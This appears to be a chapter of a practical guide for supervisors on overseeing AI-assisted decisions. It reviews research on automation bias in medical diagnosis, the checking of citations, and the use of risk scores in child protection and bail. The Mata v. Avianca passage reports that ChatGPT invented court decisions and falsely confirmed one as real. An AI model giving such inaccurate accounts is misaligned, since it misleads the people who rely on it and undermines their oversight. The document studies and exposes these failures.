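Anyone can read Mrs Okafor's payslip or look up the regulation. But if an AI system labels a recording of a heartbeat "abnormal", a supervisor without medical training can play the recording and still be unable to tell whether the label is right. Many outputs, such as a letter that classifies a redundancy payment, fall between these two cases.

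A recent experiment suggests that having an expert check the output works less well than most managers would assume. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and were told that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

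The researchers had edited the advice so that it got steadily worse. It was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed the sound wave from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing would have scored about 50%. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last block, so the 42% of responses that were wrong all agreed with it. Half of the participants also judged each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those unaided judgements did not decline, so the sounds had not become harder. From the second block onwards, people using the failing system were more accurate than it was but less accurate than people working without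 it.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of them said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

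The paper calls its participants physicians, but over a third were final-year medical students, and only 11 of the 48 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, though a group of 11 is too small to show much. Participants also had no patient to examine. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, so a real fault would probably be subtler and harder to notice.

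Schlicker and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients (Biro and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that doctors do not reliably catch AI errors. They conclude that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. So a month in which the letter office's caseworkers report no problems is poor evidence that the system is working.

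### How wrong advice affects experienced people

The best-known experiment on the subject used mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 images looked, alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. There was no such product. The researchers made all of the first ten suggestions correct, to build up trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

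| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. Sánchez points out that a real product would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to hospital practice.

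Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as clear without a false mark from the AI system, but only 23% when it marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without the false mark. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the contrast with the mammogram result may be partly luck.

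*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered doctors' diagnostic scores even though the doctors had been trained to evaluate AI output. All 44 doctors, from several institutions in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with incorrect recommendations, the loss averaged about 28 points on each.

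Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is an effect of wrong information, not of automation bias. The trial's design can't rule that out, because every doctor had AI recommendations available. The 14 points therefore measure the difference between good and bad advice, and some of that difference is the help that good advice gives. Measuring how much bad advice worsens doctors' unaided performance would require a third group with no advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. Sánchez describes another experiment that supports the objection. Doctors received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally.

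The remedy for wrong letters may depend on which account is right. If people trust machines too much, an office could try to make them more sceptical of machines. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, they need quicker access to the payslip rather than more scepticism about AI.

Experiments with planted errors may also exaggerate how much people copy. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a statistical analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught a particular wrong assessment.

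### Whether explanations help people find errors

Vendors often say that explanations solve this problem because they let a reviewer see where the system's reasons go wrong. The largest recent test of this idea involved nearly 800 people. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked 623 people with no medical background whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only its answer and its level of confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered most to the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation.

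| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the system was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the system, whether its answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers did more harm when they came with a written explanation, and the difference was larger than chance would easily produce. In one case the system called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Such a mismatch is a warning sign for melanoma, and the mole was slightly lopsided. A person who doesn't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be has no basis for objecting.

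The explanations also looked more informative than they were. One model made the diagnosis and another, GPT-4V, wrote reasons to support it, so those reasons didn't show how the system had reached its answer. GPT-4V is now an old model, and the researchers note that their instructions may have made it sound confident. A newer model might express more doubt, but it might also write more persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

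The study's 153 primary care doctors behaved differently. Their task was harder because they had to name the likely diagnoses themselves from a wide range of skin diseases. With AI help, the share whose first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 points from 11.5%, and wrong AI answers hardly affected the doctors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead researcher Orson Xu says that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

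That account is plausible, but the result supports it less than it first appears to. Without help, the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so a wrong answer could not lower their accuracy much. A better comparison is with the 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the system more than the doctors did, but each student saw only two or three wrong answers, which is little evidence to judge them by.

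Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors did best when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation. They did 8 points worse with a written explanation, but that gap could be chance. Written explanations did help doctors match their confidence more closely to their accuracy, so they were surer when they were right.

Other research on skin cancer is more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that accuracy improved with explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations made dermatologists trust the system more and feel surer of their diagnoses. A vendor may well quote a result like the second one, but trust and confidence also rose among the people misled by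 wrong explanations.

A supervisor without clinical training is in the same position as the 623 members of the public, rather than the doctors. Fok and Weld's theory implies that an explanation is useful to such a supervisor if it points to evidence, such as "the payslip dated 28 March, page 4".

### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

Another common proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's, so that they will notice when the two conflict and have some grounds for keeping their own answer.

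Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who judged each sound before seeing the advice ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. They often abandoned a better answer they had already written down. With 24 people in each group, the result is not enough to conclude that judging first is harmful, but it is evidence against judging first offering much protection.

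The dermatology study gives the proposal somewhat more support. Final accuracy was about the same whether or not doctors saw the AI's answer first. But among doctors who got written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right.

In a trial with 70 American doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI answers first. They used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Doctors scored 75% on written cases with their usual resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the system, and 85% when the system answered first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the system's answer first scored about 9 points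 higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The system was usually right, so the trial can't show which order is safer when it is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found a problem that a supervisor could easily miss. Doctors who answered first typed their diagnoses into the system, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% of the time when the AI had. The system may have been repeating the doctor's opinion. Similarly, if a caseworker types "I think this should be a refusal" and the system then drafts a refusal, their agreement is very weak evidence that refusal is the right decision.

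The better reason for having people decide first may be that it leaves a record. Suppose caseworkers choose between award and refusal before they see the draft, and are right 80% of the time. If the system is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to theirs, they will disagree with it on 26% of claims (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If the system got every claim wrong, they would disagree on 80%. The supervisor could see that change in a weekly count, even if every caseworker then accepted the draft. Sánchez proposes monitoring disagreement in a similar way, but notes that nobody has yet validated it as a safety measure. Deciding first also takes up the time the draft was meant to save, so it probably makes sense for only some of the letters.

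### How a team can improve while missing errors

It may seem odd that people follow so many wrong answers and yet do better with AI than without it. The dermatology figures show how this happens. With written explanations, members of the public gained 13.4 points on the ten images where the system was right and lost 21.1 points on the two where it was wrong. The average change over the 12 images is

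(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 points

which is the overall improvement that Xu and colleagues measured. The gain on a correct answer is smaller than the loss on a wrong one, but there are five times as many correct answers. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, the benefit would disappear once the system's accuracy fell to about 61%. People would then be worse off for having it, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that many of them wouldn't notice.

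The strongest evidence that AI support can help in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings, some of which a radiologist might have caught earlier, were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the rate with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

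In the same trial, AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Sánchez. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar gains in Denmark's national programme, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, and in a German study of 463,094 women. None of the Swedish analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

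The Swedish trial measured a whole arrangement, in which AI marked suspicious areas and also decided which images needed two readers and which needed one, so its results don't show that radiologists are good at catching the system's mistakes. In a much smaller study of those mistakes, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. For cancers the system had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, Sánchez reports. The researchers had deliberately included many more errors than a reader would normally meet.

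Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a system marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers working alone would find 71% of both the marked and the unmarked ones. With the system, they find 85% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the unmarked ones. Their total rises from 71 to about 80, because they find about 13 more of the marked cancers and three fewer of the unmarked. The programme has improved overall, but three women are told they are clear when a reader working alone would have found their cancers.

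Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because a mark on a mammogram is much easier to check than a proposed diagnosis. This is a hypothesis, but it fits an earlier trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a clear improvement with a system designed for collaboration, so how doctors and the AI work together also matters.

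In the later blocks of the heart-sound experiment, after the system had failed, people were the only reason any of the answers were right. This is a counterexample to an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Medical Economics describes as arguing that where AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats the two together, so a supervising doctor may make care worse. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of a health technology company co-wrote the essay. The experiment's first block does fit their argument, since the system was right 90% of the time and the people using it only 81%.

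Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for whether human oversight has worked. People and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people without it. A supervisor should determine which standard the office is trying to meet, because the same results can meet one and not the other.

### What a supervisor can check in specialist work

A supervisor with no clinical or legal training can check much of a medical summary or a legal memo. Names, dates of birth, sums and the side of the body should match the records. Quoted words should appear in the cited document, which one search can confirm. If the referral letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the summary lists no allergies, the summary has failed, even if its diagnosis is correct.

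Citations are the most useful thing to check. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, lists invented references and inaccurate summaries among the risks of language models, and checking for these takes more patience than expertise.

| Question | How to check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the title in a library catalogue, a court database or the publisher's own site | Whether it supports the claim |
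| Does it say what the output claims? | Find the sentence and read the paragraphs around it | Whether the source is right |
| Is it still current? | Look for a later version, a retraction or a repeal | Whether it applies to this case |

The best-known failure is the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation produced no independent evidence, but an ordinary search of a legal database would have exposed the problem before the lawyers filed the brief.

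A broken link is weaker evidence against a citation than a failed search. The blogger rdbruce asked Google's Gemini for papers on automation bias, and the first result had a promising title about automation bias in clinical decisions but a link that didn't work. Publishers sometimes move pages, so the next step is to search for the title and the authors separately. If neither the journal nor a library catalogue has a record of the paper, the supervisor can reject the citation and should then check every other citation in the document.

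A real source may still be wrong. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) describes an experiment by Thunstrom and colleagues in which chatbots treated a made-up disease as real and answered questions about it. A supervisor who followed a citation to one of the invented accounts of the disease would have found a real document that said exactly what the chatbot claimed. Familiar branding doesn't show that an answer is correct either. An article on Doximity, a network for doctors, points out that a journal's logo beside an AI answer reflects a business deal, and that the journal's editors have not reviewed the answer.

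A supervisor who knows neither medicine nor law can't judge whether a diagnosis follows from the scan, or a legal conclusion from the cases. But they can send the same scan or file to a second specialist, without showing them the system's answer or the first specialist's. If the second opinion differs, the supervisor still won't know who is right, but they have a good reason to hold the decision until the two specialists have talked.

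## Reviewing decisions made with risk scores

Some AI systems forecast what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Even before the outcome is known, a supervisor can check a good deal about the decision someone made after seeing the forecast.

### What a score means for one child

Much of the best evidence comes from American child protection agencies, which receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a tool that helps teams in a Colorado county decide which reports to investigate. The tool gives each reported child a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

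Even a child with the highest score is slightly more likely to stay at home than to leave, because the forecast chance of leaving is 48%. Neither outcome would show whether that forecast was right, since a single case can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

The score is also narrower than the team's decision, which is whether to investigate today's report. The tool doesn't use that report at all and relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child scores 1. A child with a long history may score 20 when the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. In either case, the team is right to depart from the score, even though the forecast may be sound.

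On the day of the decision, before anyone knows how the child's life will turn out, a supervisor can check whether the facts that went into the score were correct and whether the reviewer considered relevant information that the tool lacked. If the reviewer departed from the score, the supervisor can also check whether the reviewer recorded a reason.

### Checking what went into the score

If the benefits office buys the vendor's back-to-work score, the supervisor can pick 20 claimants, ask the vendor for the values the tool used for each, and compare them with the original documents. If a qualification in the documents is missing from those values, that is an error whether or not the claimant later finds work. The vendor has to supply the values from when the tool produced the score, because the records may have changed since.

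Zeros and blanks deserve the most attention. "Previous jobs: 0" may mean that the claimant has never worked, or that the tool failed to find her work history. Duplicate records cause a similar problem. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a child protection score since August 2016. Its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that the county's software doesn't catch every case where one person has two identity numbers. A score can therefore omit records held under the other number. In April 2017, about 10% of reports had no score because the county held too little data on the family. Having no score is different from having a low one, and staff investigated a quarter of the unscored reports in the tool's first year.

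The supervisor also needs a list of what the tool uses and what it leaves out. In the Colorado county, the full list of several hundred possible inputs is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which inputs the final formula uses. A supervisor there could confirm that an input was correct without knowing whether it affected the score. If an input is wrong, technical staff or the vendor can correct it and recalculate the score to show how much the error changed it in that case.

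Correcting a single case may leave the error in the underlying data. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary, an analysis of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found no mechanism for amending past data. If a mother proves that an old report concerned a different family, a note on her file may help her today, but the same error could raise her score the next time somebody phones the hotline. The supervisor can check for this by requesting the correction and then a new score.

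A forecast can be wrong even when its inputs are correct, because the inputs may be poor predictors or the tool may weight them wrongly. Detecting either problem takes many cases and someone with statistical training.

### The fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County provides a rare record of what happened when a tool in use had wrong inputs. Its hotline staff, called screeners, decide which reports to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove each child from home and the chance that somebody will report the child again. Screeners see the highest score in the household. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory" flag, but a screener can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

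Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. When the tool looked up a family in the live database, the search sometimes returned zero when the true value was not zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have shown.

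Among cases that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those where the tool had understated the risk, and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the agency then offered services to more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the investigators who made those decisions didn't see the scores, so the scores can't have swayed them directly.

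Screeners could do this because they had independent evidence. They had the details of the call and could open the records the tool was supposed to read. If the tool counted no earlier reports on a family, a screener could find six in the county's system. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the evidence and the experience both helped, but the study can't show how much each mattered. They also point out that the tool displayed only a score. If it had listed its inputs, a screener might have noticed the false zeros, or might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

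Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova are more cautious in the 2022 version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They explain that the fault didn't affect families at random. Families with understated scores may have been in more trouble than other families with the same correct score. So the screeners may have been reacting to an alarming call or a thick file, without suspecting that the score was wrong. The result is still good evidence that they didn't follow the score blindly.

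The two versions also give different impressions of the flags. The 2020 paper reported that screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, so they appeared to be correcting its mistakes. The later version compared the mistakenly flagged cases with unflagged ones. Cases with a mistaken flag were more likely to be investigated, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that screeners may have followed some of the mistaken flags. The two comparisons can both be right, because screeners may have followed mistaken flags less often than correct ones and still have investigated more families than they would have without the mistaken flags.

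The counts in the 2022 version also show how widespread the problem was:

| Score that screeners saw | Reports | Share of 10,946 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than it should have been | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the differences were small, and some weren't errors, since details about a family can change after the call. But 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag didn't. Screeners handled these cases for well over a year, often sensibly, but neither version of the paper indicates that they worked out what was wrong with the tool.

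In a survey that the county describes, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technical staff. But the tool had other problems in its early months, including missing and duplicate identity numbers, so these complaints may have had several causes. As of its August 2018 FAQ, the county was still planning to let screeners report a surprising score from within the tool.

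Neither version of the paper explains how the county found the fault, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it afterwards. Before the launch, researchers had checked that the county's computers gave the right scores for people in old records, but a system can pass that test and still fail when it searches a live database. A more direct test is to save each live score, recalculate a batch of them later from the original records, and compare the two. Technical staff have to do the recalculation, but the supervisor can ask for it every month and can understand a result such as "two-thirds of the flags were missing" without training.

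### Two studies of caseworkers in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested whether a score helps when staff often depart from it, in a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the tool's scores for about half of the households, chosen at random. One person read the allegation aloud, another (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and then the team discussed what to do.

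Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so this result alone isn't conclusive. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and for that result the same probability was about 5%. The hospital records strengthen the trial because neither the tool nor the agency produced them. The trial didn't detect any change in how often the agency removed children or received new reports about them, though it was too small to rule out a change in removals.

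The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they didn't get this result by following it. But they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they didn't investigate came to less harm afterwards than equivalent children in the other group, and investigators found injuries more often among those they did visit. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the teams more time to think about the new allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to think about the history.

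*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. The researchers transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see a score for only some of them. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a member to bring up the child's cuts again. In the other, a score of 20 made the team unwilling to leave an allegation of sexual abuse to a case that was already open.

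More often, the teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and explained away those that didn't. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless". One team closed a case with a score of 19, saying the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Neither found a clear link between a child's score and the decision to investigate. They may differ mainly in when teams saw the score. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had discussed the report and reached a view, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. In the trial, teams saw it before the discussion, so it could affect what they talked about. Counting reversed decisions, as Eiermann and colleagues did, would miss nearly all of that effect, because the trial teams had no earlier decision to reverse.

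Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly varying the order, and the studies differ in other ways. The Douglas County teams were new to the tool, and the transcripts don't show what happened to the children. Grimon and Mills note that even a larger trial in that county was too small to detect effects on children's outcomes. The two changed decisions are therefore weak evidence that the score was useless there, but better evidence that a supervisor can't measure a tool's influence by asking how often it changed somebody's mind.

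### How judges use risk scores

Studies of judges are less favourable to human discretion. American courts use risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and a judge is usually free to ignore the scores.

In Virginia, sentencing judges received scores for the risk that certain offenders would commit another crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentencing before and after the scores were introduced. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young offenders, who tend to get high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many judges think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. The tool doesn't measure blame, so this leniency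 looks like a mistake if the only aim is to predict crime.

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. The gap between Black and white defendants widened. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright gives two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A statewide average could hide both patterns, so a supervisor would need to compare overrides across offices and across groups of people with the same score.

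*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), is the most direct study of whether overrides improve accuracy. They used the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges to estimate how well each judge's overrides predicted pretrial misconduct. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

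In a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail in some of about 1,900 cases, chosen at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the assessment didn't make the decisions more accurate either, and that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse.

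These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Wisconsin experiment involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The courts also used different tools. And in every study of bail, nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so the results depend partly on how the researchers dealt with the missing outcomes.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in Maryland where somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. As Fogliato and colleagues describe it, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low. By contrast, the screeners in Allegheny County did best with scores that were too low. Reviewers may catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, so a supervisor should check both.

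### When overrides help

Across these studies, overrides tend to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks. The hotline screeners had the call and the original records. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the more successful bail judges seem to have used information that wasn't in the score. A reviewer who has only the tool's inputs and weighs them by instinct has much less to add. For any override, a supervisor can ask what information the reviewer had that the tool didn't.

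The effect of human discretion on racial disparities is harder to predict. After Allegheny County introduced the tool, screeners investigated 62% of reports about Black children and 53% of other reports, the same nine-point gap as before. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated the reports with the highest scores. Discretion therefore kept the gap smaller in Allegheny County, but it widened the gap in Kentucky.

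The Colorado trial suggests that a score can also reduce human bias. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were much the same when teams had it. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The tool also appeared to narrow the differences in harm between several groups, but the researchers found an error in an earlier calculation and no longer treat that result as statistically reliable in the latest version of the paper.

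A supervisor can look for a problem like Kentucky's with simple counts. Among people with scores in the same range, the supervisor can compare how often reviewers depart from the score in each direction for each group. A difference between groups is a good reason to read the files and to ask someone with statistical training whether chance could explain it. It isn't proof of bias, since the groups may differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

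### What an override rate shows

Many organisations report how often staff override a tool, and some treat the figure as a measure of human oversight. The Polish employment service used to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. In Spain, police use VioGén to rate the risk to women who report violence by a partner. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating about 95% of the time.

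These figures may mean that the tools were good or that staff weren't really checking. A little algebra shows why the rate can't distinguish the two. Take the letter system, where a draft can be plainly right or wrong. If e is the share of drafts with errors, c the share of those that caseworkers correct, and w the share of good drafts that they change unnecessarily, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

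An override rate of 5% could come from a system that gets 5% of letters wrong and caseworkers who catch every error. It could also come from a system that gets 25% wrong and caseworkers who catch one error in five. Or the system could be perfect and the caseworkers could be spoiling one good letter in 20. The supervisor needs separate evidence about the errors to tell which is happening, and that evidence is harder to get for risk scores.

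People also interpret the same rate in opposite ways. In Allegheny County's first year with the tool, staff investigated only 63% of the reports with a "mandatory" flag. The county cites this as evidence that the scores don't dictate decisions. Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, cited a similar figure from the county and drew a different conclusion. Staff had dismissed 30% of the highest-risk cases, which she took as a sign that the tool made too many errors. The screeners' handling of the faulty scores suggests that some overrides were sensible, but it can't show that all were.

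Override rates also depend on how they are defined. The county later reported that staff had followed 61% of the flags between December 2016 and November 2018. The news agency AP reported that Carnegie Mellon University researchers had found that social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. To compare such figures, a supervisor has to know which cases they cover, what counts as disagreement, and whether staff may override the tool in both directions. VioGén is meant to let officers raise a rating but not lower it, so a 5% override rate there would not measure how often ratings were too high.

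The figures become more useful when the supervisor splits them by score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published these for the tool's first year:

| Score category | Share of reports that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 63% |
| High | 49% |
| Medium | 43% |
| Low | 30% |
| No score | 25% |

Staff closed more than a third of the cases that the tool flagged as most serious and investigated nearly a third of those it scored lowest. If a supervisor counted only overruled flags, the override rate would leave out the investigations of low-scoring families.

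It also helps to know how often staff would have agreed with the tool without seeing its scores. Fogliato and colleagues applied the tool to reports from before its launch and found that screeners had investigated 65% of those it would have flagged. After launch, they investigated 77% of such reports. Most of the apparent agreement therefore existed before anyone had seen a score. An office can measure this by running a new tool for a month with the scores hidden. If decisions match the tool 70% of the time in that month and 99% once the scores are visible, staff are probably deferring to it. This comparison doesn't show whether deferring makes their decisions better.

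If the override rate is very low, the supervisor should look at how people work. According to accounts of the Polish system, clerks seldom changed a profile because they lacked time, feared trouble with their managers or believed that the computer was objective. The supervisor can ask staff about each of these reasons, and can sit with a clerk for an afternoon to see whether anybody opens the file. The supervisor should also investigate a very high rate, because the tool may be bad or may provide information that the staff don't need.

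Comparing individual reviewers could be valuable, since the bail study found large differences among judges. But overrides are often rare, and three overrides out of 60 cases is not meaningfully different from six. Caseworkers may also get different kinds of cases, unless the office assigns them at random. A low override count is a reason to read the files before drawing any conclusion about the caseworker.

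### Recording the reasons

When staff record their reason for overriding a risk score, the supervisor can check the override long before the outcome is known. The reason works best if it includes a fact and where to find it. For example, the supervisor can confirm "The father moved out on 3 March, see page 2 of the school's report" in a minute, but has nothing to check if the reason is only "professional judgement".

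| Reason for departing from the score | What the supervisor can check |
|---|---|
| "The old report concerns a different family." | The original record, and whether anybody has corrected it |
| "The tool doesn't know about last night's injury." | The list of inputs, and the evidence of the injury |
| "The law requires us to investigate." | The text of the rule, and whether the allegation meets it |
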